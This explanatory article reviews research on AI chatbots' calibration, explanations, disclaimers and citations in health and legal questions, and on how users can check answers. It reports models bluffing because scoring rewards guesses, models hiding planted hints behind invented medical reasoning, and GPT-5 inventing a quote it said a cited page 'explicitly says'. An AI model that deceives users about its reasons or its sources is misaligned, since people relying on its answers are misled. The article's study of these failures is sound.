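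*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) argues that models' confidence also doesn't fall when medical information is missing. One test added warnings such as "Some clinical details may be incomplete" to exam questions, and models' accuracy hardly changed. But the researchers hadn't removed any details, so there was no strong reason for a model's confidence to fall.

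The paper's other test replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Some models still chose a wrong option with high confidence, which is a failure. However, the question still contained everything needed to work out the right answer, so the test measures whether models notice a missing option more than whether they notice a missing symptom.

### Why models guess

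*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, traces confident errors to two stages of training. The first is learning from text. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from other facts, so it has to have seen the date, preferably more than once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the paper's theory predicts that a model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

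Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage it. Most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know", so any guess that might be right raises its average score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten well-known tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

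One proposal is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold, *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If *t* is 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure can then expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering, so it should abstain. If it is 95% sure, it can expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so it should answer.

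The arithmetic correctly shows what the scoring rules reward, but the paper doesn't compare models trained under different rules, so it doesn't establish how much of models' bluffing comes from test scores. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before its later training and worse calibrated afterwards, which supports the paper's explanation. That change would also fit the explanation in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones.

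Some researchers think hallucination can't be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can avoid it on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could answer a fixed list of questions correctly and say "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would be of little use, but it shows that developers can reduce false answers by having a model answer fewer questions.

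### Doctors' confidence

In a 2013 experiment, 118 American general internists diagnosed two easier and two harder written cases. They got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. The more confident they were, the fewer extra tests they requested. But they asked for more reference material on the harder cases, so they seem to have noticed the difficulty more than their confidence scores suggest.

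Doctors in training show a similar pattern. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, interns were right on 65% of easy cases and 40% of difficult ones, while their confidence was 6.3 on easy cases and 5.4 on difficult ones. Differences in confidence accounted for 18% of the variation in accuracy on easy cases and 2% on difficult ones. Telling interns how they had done, or giving them information about the diagnosis, improved the match between confidence and accuracy on easy cases only.

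*The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* found that residents wanted to consult another resource in 59% of the cases they got right and 68% of those they got wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. Across residents, average confidence was barely related to average accuracy, but this doesn't show whether each resident was more confident when right. Residents rated the cases they got right as less complex, so asking a doctor how complex a case is might be more informative than asking how confident they are.

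Confidence can be a better guide to accuracy in a narrow task. *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience* asked clinicians to diagnose marks on the face from images, in versions of the task that differed in the number of possible diagnoses. With the most possible diagnoses, they were right 48.7% of the time overall and 52.8% when they felt confident. With the fewest, the figures were 71.2% and 78.1%.

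These studies used different cases from the AI tests, so they can't show whether doctors or models are better calibrated. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) allows a more direct comparison because models and dermatologists rated the same photographs. The models' average confidence was 3.0 to 3.2 out of 5, and the dermatologists' was 2.65.

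Each model reported almost the same confidence in its first choice in every case. A clinic that referred patients only when the model reported low confidence would therefore miss the cases that dermatologists found uncertain. But the researchers counted a model's diagnosis as correct if any of three dermatologists had listed it, so the study can't show whether the dermatologists' confidence was justified.

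### Tone and length

Most people never ask a chatbot how confident it is as a number and instead judge its confidence from how it writes. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works by showing American adults questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asking how likely each answer was to be right. The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers with scores of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60 on the same measure, not far above guessing.

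The researchers then varied the wording and the length. People trusted an answer most when it began "I am sure", less when it began "I am somewhat sure", and least when it began "I am not sure". They also trusted longer explanations more, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations were typically 115 words and its short ones 34.

Matching a chatbot's wording to its internal confidence would help. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the two matched, people's trust was better calibrated and they were better at spotting errors. Yet they didn't answer more questions correctly. Most knew little about the subjects, and they had nobody else to ask during the experiment. A warning that the chatbot is unsure about ibuprofen is more useful to someone who can call a pharmacist.

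The models in this experiment are old, but there is no obvious reason why readers would be less impressed by length now. A user can't correct for this just by telling a chatbot to express more doubt, because it may then add "I am not sure" to both right and wrong answers.

### Explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes what led to the answer, but an explanation can sound sensible without being faithful. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer 100 medical exam questions and to quote the words in the question that supported each reason. When the researchers blanked out one quoted passage at a time, the answer changed only about 10% of the time.

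That is weak evidence that the explanations were unfaithful. A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia from a fever, a cough and a shadow on an X-ray would usually reach the same diagnosis without the cough, and might still have relied on all three.

Afolabi and colleagues also conclude that removing passages helped more often than it hurt, even though overall accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points. They compared the percentage of wrong answers that became right with the percentage of right answers that became wrong. GPT-5 initially had only about eight wrong answers, so a few corrections were a large percentage of them.

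Their test with false hints is more convincing. They added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" when B was wrong. GPT-5 chose the hinted option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, but GPT-5's and Gemini's almost never did. Instead, the explanations gave medical reasons for an answer that the hint had evidently produced. A model may reasonably treat such a line as an answer key, so these rates don't apply to a patient who mentions a friend's opinion. But if that opinion sways the chatbot, its explanation may not mention it.

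Lay readers may also find it hard to tell better explanations from worse ones. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from three models, including GPT-5, to 30 real health questions. The physicians rated GPT-5 highest on most measures, while the laypeople rated all three about equally. Laypeople found GPT-5's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete.

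An unfaithful explanation can still be worth reading, because someone can check its claims. If a chatbot writes that ibuprofen doesn't affect bleeding, a pharmacist can reject that claim whatever led the model to make it.

### Disclaimers

In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) collected 35,055 answers from 41 models to questions about mental health. They wrote three versions of each of 19 cases, in the voices of a clinician, a relative and the person affected, then used GPT-5.6 Luna to classify the answers. It classified 85% as advising the user to consult a professional and 11% as including a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model is not a doctor.

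The 85% may be somewhat high. In a sample of answers that people also read, the people found the advice in 74% and GPT-5.6 Luna found it in 85%. Two people reading the same answer often disagreed about whether it contained the advice.

The advice appeared in 95% of answers to patients and relatives, compared with 66% of answers to clinicians. Flathers and colleagues didn't mark answers right or wrong, so their study doesn't show whether wrong answers included the advice more often. Advice that appears in 95% of answers could hardly help readers identify the wrong ones anyway. If 10% of answers were wrong and all of those included the advice, the error rate among answers with the advice would be 10/95, or about 10.5%.

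Disclaimers about not being a doctor were less common, and their frequency varied widely between models. Twenty-one of the 41 models included one in fewer than 2% of answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91%. A disclaimer therefore mostly reflects which model wrote the answer, rather than doubt about the answer.

Seeing a professional can still be good advice, particularly for someone with a serious illness, but specific conditions attached to a recommendation are more informative. Of 541 answers that mentioned a benzodiazepine (a type of sedative) for anxiety, 539 warned about dependence, set a time limit or noted that it shouldn't be the first treatment. Someone who has already taken the drug for months can compare these conditions with their own situation.

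An answer that advises seeing a doctor can also leave out something important. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that US regulators have approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked simply for a recommendation, models suggested it in 92% of answers to clinicians and 18% of answers to patients. This may be because the answers to patients left the choice of drug to the doctor. When patients asked specifically about medication, 79% of answers recommended it.

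## Checking an answer against its sources

Opening the sources that an AI assistant cites can expose a wrong answer, but wrong answers often come with a source that seems to support them. In the main experiment on this, 11 of an AI system's 24 wrong answers had a citation that physicians judged supportive (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*). The paper also cites a study in which people trusted an answer more when it had citations, even random ones.

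Most people don't open the sources. Research cited in *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people who see one of Google's AI-written summaries rarely check it against the pages it links to.

### Four questions about a citation

Suppose a chatbot tells the person on warfarin that a few days of ibuprofen is safe, and cites a page on a hospital's website. The page may not exist. If it does, it may discuss back pain without mentioning warfarin, or make the same claim about people who take no blood thinner. Or it may be accurate and relevant but include a warning about stomach ulcers that the chatbot left out.

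*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions: whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the user's situation. It argues that a list of links often shows only that the sources exist. A fourth question is whether the answer omits anything important, because an answer can be dangerously incomplete even when its sources pass the other three checks.

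| Question | What a layperson can usually do | What usually takes training |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Open the link, or search for the title or case name | Tracing a ruling or paper that free databases don't hold |
| Does it say what the answer claims? | Look for the number, quotation or recommendation | Judging whether a technical passage proves the claim or only covers the same topic |
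| Is it current, and does it apply to this person and place? | Check the date, the country and who the advice is for | Knowing whether a later ruling has replaced it, or whether a trial's results fit a particular patient |
| Did the answer leave out something important? | Read the rest of the page for warnings and exceptions | Knowing what a complete answer would contain |

### Does the source exist?

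Invented sources are the easiest problem to catch, and they are less common than they were in 2023, though the improvement hasn't been steady. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were to cases that didn't exist, or joined one case's name to another's reference number. The rate fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024 but was back up to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, so there is more to check. Courts have penalised many people who filed invented citations without checking them.

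A source that a chatbot cites may be real even if a search doesn't find it. The researchers' test of citation checking included 132 genuine citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database of American rulings, didn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, and a person who relied on CourtListener alone could easily make the same mistake. A failed search is stronger evidence of an invented case in Canada, where the free database CanLII has nearly complete coverage of cases decided since 2001.

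Invented references have also reached medical journals. Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026) reports on an audit that found 4,046 invented references among 97.1 million in biomedical papers, or about one in 24,000. A reference in a published paper is therefore still very likely to be real, but the rate of invented ones has risen more than twelvefold since 2023.

### Does the source support the answer?

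Often a cited page exists but doesn't support the sentence that cites it. SourceCheckup, an automated test described in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), measures how often this happens in medicine. GPT-4 writes questions based on pages from the Mayo Clinic, from a reference work for doctors and from a Reddit forum. The model under test answers and lists its sources. GPT-4 then splits the answer into single statements and compares each one with every source. A statement passes if at least one source supports it. On a sample of 284 pairs of statements and sources, GPT-4 agreed with the majority view of three doctors 88% of the time.

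The published version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), tested seven models on 800 questions. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support. An unsupported statement can still be true. However, the test was lenient, because a statement passed if any page the model had cited supported it, even one cited for something else.

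More recently, in September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues put 3,611 health questions to Google and examined its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above the search results. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements they could check, with a plausible range of 45% to 69%. Of all the statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. One Overview advised a parent to keep their child awake after a bump to the head, but none of the cited pages gave that advice.

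These results don't show that citations have got worse since SourceCheckup, because the questions were different and Agnoli and colleagues compared each statement only with the pages cited for it. They also mention a study of non-medical searches in which only 11% of claims lacked support. Still, some evidence suggests that better models don't solve the problem by themselves. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 made more claims than GPT-4o but a similar share of them lacked support. The wording of the request for citations made a large difference.

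Human authors misreport sources too. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies of medical publications and found that 16.9% of references misreported the source. About half of these errors were serious, such as citing a paper that never mentions the disease. A typical minor error was writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. These rates are lower than those for AI, but researchers marked the human and AI texts in different ways.

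Deciding whether a source supports a claim is hard, even for people with relevant training. Jin and colleagues asked three people with biomedical training to judge whether the abstracts of 100 papers supported a claim, contradicted it or did neither. Each person's first judgment matched the group's later consensus in only 73 to 78 cases. Partial support causes much of the difficulty. One claim in their tests was that four treatments help with post-traumatic stress disorder, but the source covered only two of them. A layperson who recognised those two names might well stop reading without noticing that the other two were missing.

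#### Legal citations

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) still cites the error rates of 17% to 33% that Magesh and colleagues found in commercial legal research tools. More recent studies have tested whether AI models can detect a bad citation when given the source.

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took citations from American court opinions and lawyers' briefs, then either replaced the cited case or changed only the page number. Fourteen model setups caught 93% to 100% of the replaced cases. They caught only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions, and 52% to 83% in briefs.

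In one example, the text attributed the words "statements must be analyzed in context" to a ruling, but the altered citation led to a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and made up a sentence that it claimed the page "explicitly says". GPT-5 gave a false assurance of this kind for about two thirds of the wrong pages it missed.

Telling the models to look for the quoted words helped, but it also made them reject more good citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rejection rate for good citations in court opinions rose from 11.9% to 36.4%. When an answer quotes a source directly, a layperson can do this check without AI by searching the page for the exact words. A wrong page number is a less serious error than a false account of the law, so Verma's figures probably understate how well models catch the errors that matter most to a client.

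In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave models 3,396 claims about recent rulings by New York's highest court, and the best models judged up to 97% of them correctly. The models were worse at detecting that a ruling didn't address a claim than that it contradicted one. A reader can point to a sentence that contradicts a claim, but has to read everything that might contain support to establish that there is none.

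### The dermatology experiment

Chanda and colleagues built CORA, an AI system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and answers from the passages it finds. They recruited 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries, who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. The physicians first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answer. The researchers instructed them to judge support separately from whether they thought CORA was right.

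Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they reconsidered their answers with CORA. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. No comparison group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about each question twice.

For 192 of the questions, three physicians rated the citations, and the researchers counted CORA's answer as supported if at least two of the three found a supportive citation. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when its answer had support and 65.8% of the time when it didn't. The percentages imply these numbers of answers:

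| | CORA right | CORA wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supportive citation | 143 | 11 | 154 |
| No supportive citation | 25 | 13 | 38 |
| Total | 168 | 24 | 192 |

A reader who rejected every unsupported answer would have avoided 13 of the 24 wrong answers but also rejected 25 right ones. Support is therefore a useful sign that an answer is right, and a lack of support is a reason to check further rather than to assume the answer is wrong.

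Citations could be dangerous when a physician started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of CORA's citations seemed to support the wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The samples are small, but the plausible ranges for the two rates don't overlap. The first could be as low as 79%, and the second could be anywhere from 17% to 53%.

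This doesn't prove that the citations changed the physicians' minds, because the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already inclined to believe it may have read the passages more generously. The wrong answers that seemed to have support may also have been more plausible than the other wrong answers.

Physicians would not have done better by ignoring citations. When the physician was wrong and CORA was right, physicians adopted the correct answer in 93 of 121 cases (77%) where citations appeared to support it, and in 17 of 50 cases (34%) without that apparent support.

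Chanda and colleagues seem to go too far when they write that no source could truly have supported CORA's wrong answers. A guideline can clearly recommend a treatment that is wrong for the patient in the question, and a textbook can be out of date. A physician who follows such a source reads it correctly but makes a mistake in applying it.

A layperson would probably do worse than these physicians. Someone with no answer of their own has less reason to doubt a wrong one, and would find it harder to tell a passage that is merely about the right disease from one that answers the question. The experiment also made checking unusually easy, because the researchers highlighted the relevant sentences and used only questions for which CORA had rated its search results sufficient, which were fewer than half of the original collection.

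Agnoli and colleagues found no link between support and accuracy in Google's AI Overviews. Overviews without citations scored about as well against physicians' marking criteria as those with citations. The difference from CORA may be due to the marking. CORA had to choose one option from a list and was instructed to use only the passages it had found. The Overviews lost most of their accuracy points for missing content, so an Overview could cite a page for every sentence and still score badly.

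### Sources that don't apply and sources left out

A person representing themselves in court can read a ruling in full, confirm that it says what the chatbot claimed, and still rely on law that no longer holds. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson note that CourtListener doesn't show whether a ruling is still good law. Paid databases usually do, so this check may require a lawyer or a law library. A source from the wrong country is easier to spot. When the law firm Allens asked Gemini about a contract near Sydney, Gemini used a Canadian guide, and anyone who opened the guide could have noticed where it came from.

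AI Overviews also left a lot out. They earned only 21.6% of the points in the physicians' criteria for a complete answer. Those criteria came from a test of chatbots, which typically write longer answers, so the score probably exaggerates how much a reader would miss. More worryingly, on 2,065 questions for which physicians had named a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, the Overview made such a claim 22.2% of the time.

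#### Do chatbots find the studies that experts find?

One way to measure omissions is to compare a chatbot's references with those of experts who have searched thoroughly. Cochrane, an international network of health researchers, publishes reviews that try to find every suitable study on a medical question. In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) took questions from 20 of these reviews, all published in 2026, after the models' training data ended. They put the questions to Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, all with web search, and asked for individual studies rather than reviews. Each question had three versions, from a patient, a clinician and a researcher, and they ran each version four times on each chatbot.

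The average answer included 39.2% of the studies in the Cochrane review. GPT-5.5 found 63.1%, Claude 37.0% and Gemini 17.3%. Much of the gap comes from how many studies each chatbot listed. Gemini listed fewer than four per answer and GPT-5.5 nearly 16, while the average review included 22. A slightly higher share of Gemini's studies appeared in the review, 69% compared with 65% of GPT-5.5's.

Asking as a patient produced less complete lists of studies than asking as a researcher (36.1% against 42.8%), with the rest of the question unchanged. Repeating the question helped, but the 36 answers to each question combined still missed about a quarter of the studies.

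The chatbots tended to find larger trials. The trials they found at least once had a median of 195 participants, compared with 97 for those they never found. Reviewers usually give larger trials more weight, so a chatbot could miss many small ones and still reach the right conclusion. But a small trial may be the only one that included patients like the person asking. The researchers didn't check the chatbots' conclusions, so the study can't show how often the missing evidence mattered.

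Cochrane's reviewers had considered and rejected about 11% of the studies in an average answer. Common reasons were an unsuitable study design, a different treatment or the wrong group of patients. Some of these studies may still have been relevant, because the chatbots were asked broader questions than the reviews addressed. But a layperson who opened one would find a real paper on the right topic, and would need some training to see why the reviewers had rejected it.

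Outright invention was rare. Liu, Jin and colleagues couldn't trace 23 references, all from Claude, compared with 7,676 that they matched to real studies.

Patients would usually do better to look for a recent Cochrane review than to assemble the trials themselves. Each review also lists the studies the reviewers rejected, with their reasons. The chatbots in this test had instructions not to use Cochrane reviews.

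### Lateral reading

An unfamiliar website may contain exactly what the chatbot claims and still be a poor source. One way to judge it is lateral reading, which means leaving the site to find out what others say about it. In 2019 Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew published a study of how ten professional fact checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford students evaluated websites. The historians and students mostly stayed on the site, and official-looking logos and web addresses often misled them. The fact checkers quickly opened new tabs to find out who was behind the site, and they reached better conclusions in much less time.

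Features of a cited page seem to be a weak guide to the quality of AI answers too. Agnoli and colleagues scored the pages that AI Overviews cited on standard signs of credibility, such as named authors, dates and disclosure of funding. Scores on one set of criteria correlated weakly with the quality of the Overview (0.10), and scores on the other had an even weaker negative correlation (−0.05). This is only indirect evidence about the pages, because an Overview can misreport a good page.

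Lateral reading can be taught, at least to teenagers. In 2022 Wineburg and colleagues reported a study of 499 high school students in one American school district. Students whose classes had six 50-minute lessons on the method became significantly better at judging online sources than a matched comparison group. The study tested teenagers and came out before ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whether such lessons help adults check a chatbot's citations.

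The method would still help the person on warfarin. A quick search might show that the site recommending ibuprofen belongs to a company that sells painkillers. But they would still have to read a trustworthy hospital's page to find out that it never mentions warfarin.

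## Asking again, asking another model, asking a professional

Two AI assistants that agree are more likely to be right than one alone, but the gain is smaller than it looks, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. A second model seems more useful for finding what an answer left out than for confirming it. A professional is probably a more independent check, especially one who gives an opinion before seeing the AI's answer.

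### What agreement is worth

Suppose two advisers answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions and each gets 10 wrong. Their agreement on an answer is stronger evidence that it is right if they made their mistakes on different questions.

| Out of 100 questions | Errors are independent | Second adviser errs in 60% of the cases where the first does | Second adviser copies the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 86 | 90 |
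| Both wrong | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| They disagree | 18 | 8 | 0 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 6.5% | 10% |

If the advisers' errors are independent, they agree on 82 answers, and only one of those is wrong. With the 60% overlap, they agree on 92, and six are wrong. Although the second adviser is equally accurate in both cases, agreement removes most of the risk of error when the errors are independent and about a third of it when they overlap.

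Disagreement is more informative. When these advisers disagree, one of them must be wrong, and it is equally likely to be either, so the chance that the first adviser is wrong rises from 10% to 50%. This is true whether or not their errors overlap, but overlap makes disagreements rarer, so the second adviser exposes four of the first one's ten errors instead of nine.

### How often models share mistakes

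In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

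Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, so their figure measures something different from the 60% in the example above. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, come closer to measuring how often one model errs when another does. They had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses to each of 400 prompts. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the models err on exactly the same prompts. If two advisers are each wrong 10% of the time, a correlation of 0.56 means that the second errs in about 60% of the cases where the first does.

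The same correlation gives a rough idea of how many independent opinions a group is worth:

Effective number of advisers = number of advisers ÷ (1 + (number of advisers − 1) × average correlation)

For these three models, that is 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4.

Some of the overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong on a question, three good models will all be marked wrong together. Because each model makes so few errors, a handful of such questions could raise the correlation a lot. Hossain and colleagues found that deliberately adding mistakes to the key hardly changed the correlation among ten weaker models. But those models were right only about 63% of the time, so their own errors would have hidden the effect.

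The models' errors seem to overlap even more in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. I would not give the gap much weight, because an unexpected event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, and the human figures come from other research.

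#### Taking a vote

Taking the majority answer from many models may not cancel out their errors, because models often make the same ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%.

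The 15 models that Manrique and colleagues tested averaged only about 75%. Although the vote lost to four of the best models, it comfortably beat that average, so the paper's conclusion that voting doesn't help is too strong. A vote can help someone who doesn't know which model is good, but anyone who can find out would do better to use a strong one.

Asking more models doesn't remove the mistakes they all make. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), all 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. That is about twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict.

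Choosing a weaker model because its errors are different isn't a good solution either. Hossain and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.07) between the errors of leading models and those of small ones. But a majority vote of six leading models and five small ones was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok.

### Asking the same model again

Repeating a question can expose an invented detail, because the detail often changes from one attempt to the next, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for a researcher's birthday. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues turned this idea into a measure in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). A program asks the model the same question several times and groups the answers that mean the same thing, however they are worded. In its simplest form, the measure is:

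Semantic entropy = −(sum over all groups of share of answers in group × log of that share)

If ten answers all warn against taking ibuprofen with warfarin, they form one group and the entropy is 0. If five warn against it and five call it safe, the entropy is 0.69, using natural logarithms. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing. The method can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time, because answers that agree give low entropy even when they are wrong.

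Such mistakes are common enough to matter. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* asked each assistant the same 150 questions about breathing problems twice, about ten days apart. ChatGPT-5.5 gave consistent responses to 94.0% of the questions, but only 88.0% of its first answers were clinically acceptable. Its responses were inconsistent on only nine questions, so at least nine of its 18 unacceptable first answers were consistent with the second. Someone who asked twice and trusted any answer that stayed the same would have accepted those nine.

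An answer can also change without being wrong. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 50 patients' questions three times each, in a new conversation each time. GPT-5.3's answers in ChatGPT named 6.7 clinical concepts on average, such as possible diagnoses, tests and referrals. Two GPT-5.3 answers to the same question shared about 65% of the concepts that appeared in either one. That works out to roughly five shared concepts, plus one or two in each answer that the other lacked.

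Asking again can therefore reveal something the first answer left out, although the addition may be unnecessary. It also produces new sources to check. When GPT-5.4 searched the web, only 17% to 18% of all the pages cited across two answers appeared in both.

#### Changing the wording

Rewording a question tests whether the answer depends on wording that shouldn't matter. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when each model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

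Much of that fall is expected even if errors are independent, because a model that is right 97% of the time would then get four answers in a row right only 88.5% of the time. The result is also a poor guide to reliability in medicine or law, because the researchers chose questions that some model had already failed, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. But it shows that one correct answer is weak evidence that a model will answer a similar question correctly.

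Asking again works best with new wording in a new conversation, so that the model's earlier answer doesn't influence the next one. The new wording shouldn't hint at the answer the person hopes for, because sycophancy could then lead the model to agree whether or not that answer is right. "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" is a better test than "Ibuprofen is fine for a few days, isn't it?"

### A second model as reviewer

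A person can also paste one assistant's answer into another and ask what is wrong or missing. Wu and colleagues tested a version of this in 2025 on the NOHARM cases. One model wrote a treatment plan, and one or two others reviewed and revised it to reduce harm. The five best three-model combinations scored 8.0 points higher on safety than the five best single models, with a plausible range of about 4 to 12 points. The five best two-model combinations fell in between. Combinations of models from different companies tended to do better than several copies of one model.

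The 8 points probably overstate the benefit. The researchers tested many more combinations than single models, so the best five combinations were more likely to owe part of their scores to chance. The highest-scoring combination also ended with LiSA 1.0, a clinical tool that was already among the safest systems on its own, so a user might have got much of the gain by asking LiSA alone. The safety score weights errors by severity, so a gain of 8 points doesn't mean that 8 fewer patients in 100 would come to harm.

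Still, it makes sense that reviewing helped here even though voting did little for multiple-choice questions. Voting has to pick one answer, and it picks the wrong one if most models share a mistake. A reviewer can improve a treatment plan just by adding a test or follow-up visit that the other model left out, and omissions caused most of the severe errors in NOHARM.

#### Checking facts

AI models seem good at checking simple medical statements. In *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* (Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn, 2026), GPT-4o checked 20 claims, half of them true. One of the false claims was "Sumatriptan is used to treat dizziness and drowsiness". GPT-4o agreed with three pharmacists on all 20. With so few claims, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 83%.

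GPT-4o did less well at checking a whole answer. The researchers invented a 23-year-old woman who takes isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause serious birth defects, and thinks she might be pregnant. GPT-4o first told her to stop the drug after a positive pregnancy test, but concluded that she should stop immediately, as the pharmacists also thought. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to look for contradictions in its answer, it missed this one. It also fact-checked the answer in 42 seconds and gave every claim it identified a rating of "true", while the pharmacists took about 18 minutes and rated three claims only "mostly true".

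GPT-4o is an old model, and it was checking its own work. A different model might have caught the contradiction, but it would still tend to approve mistakes it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues found this when they used one model's answers to mark other models. The scores were too high for models less accurate than the marker and too low for more accurate ones. A weaker assistant may therefore reject a correct answer from a better one.

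#### Checking for omissions

AI models are less reliable at judging whether an answer is complete. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared three models' ratings of answers to patients' questions with clinicians' judgments. Given one complete and one incomplete answer, the models would rate the complete one higher only 49% to 66% of the time, depending on the model, the questions and the instructions, compared with 50% for guessing.

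Even when a model and a clinician both rated an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of cases. In one answer to a pregnant patient, the clinician flagged the lack of a warning about weights that could fall on her abdomen, while the model flagged the lack of a list of danger signs and a mention of pre-eclampsia, a serious complication of pregnancy. Both additions could be worthwhile, so a mismatch doesn't show that the model was wrong. The three models were also smaller or older than the best available in 2026.

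A reviewer's list of missing items is therefore more useful to a user than its verdict. The user can look up or ask about each item, whereas "this answer is complete" is very weak evidence that nothing is missing.

### When the answers conflict

If two assistants disagree, even a long web search may not be enough to work out which is right. In *GPQA* (2023), Rein, Hou and colleagues tested people on difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with advanced training in a different field spent more than half an hour per question on average, with unrestricted access to the web, and got 34% right. Guessing among the four options would have given 25%, and experts in the relevant field got 65%.

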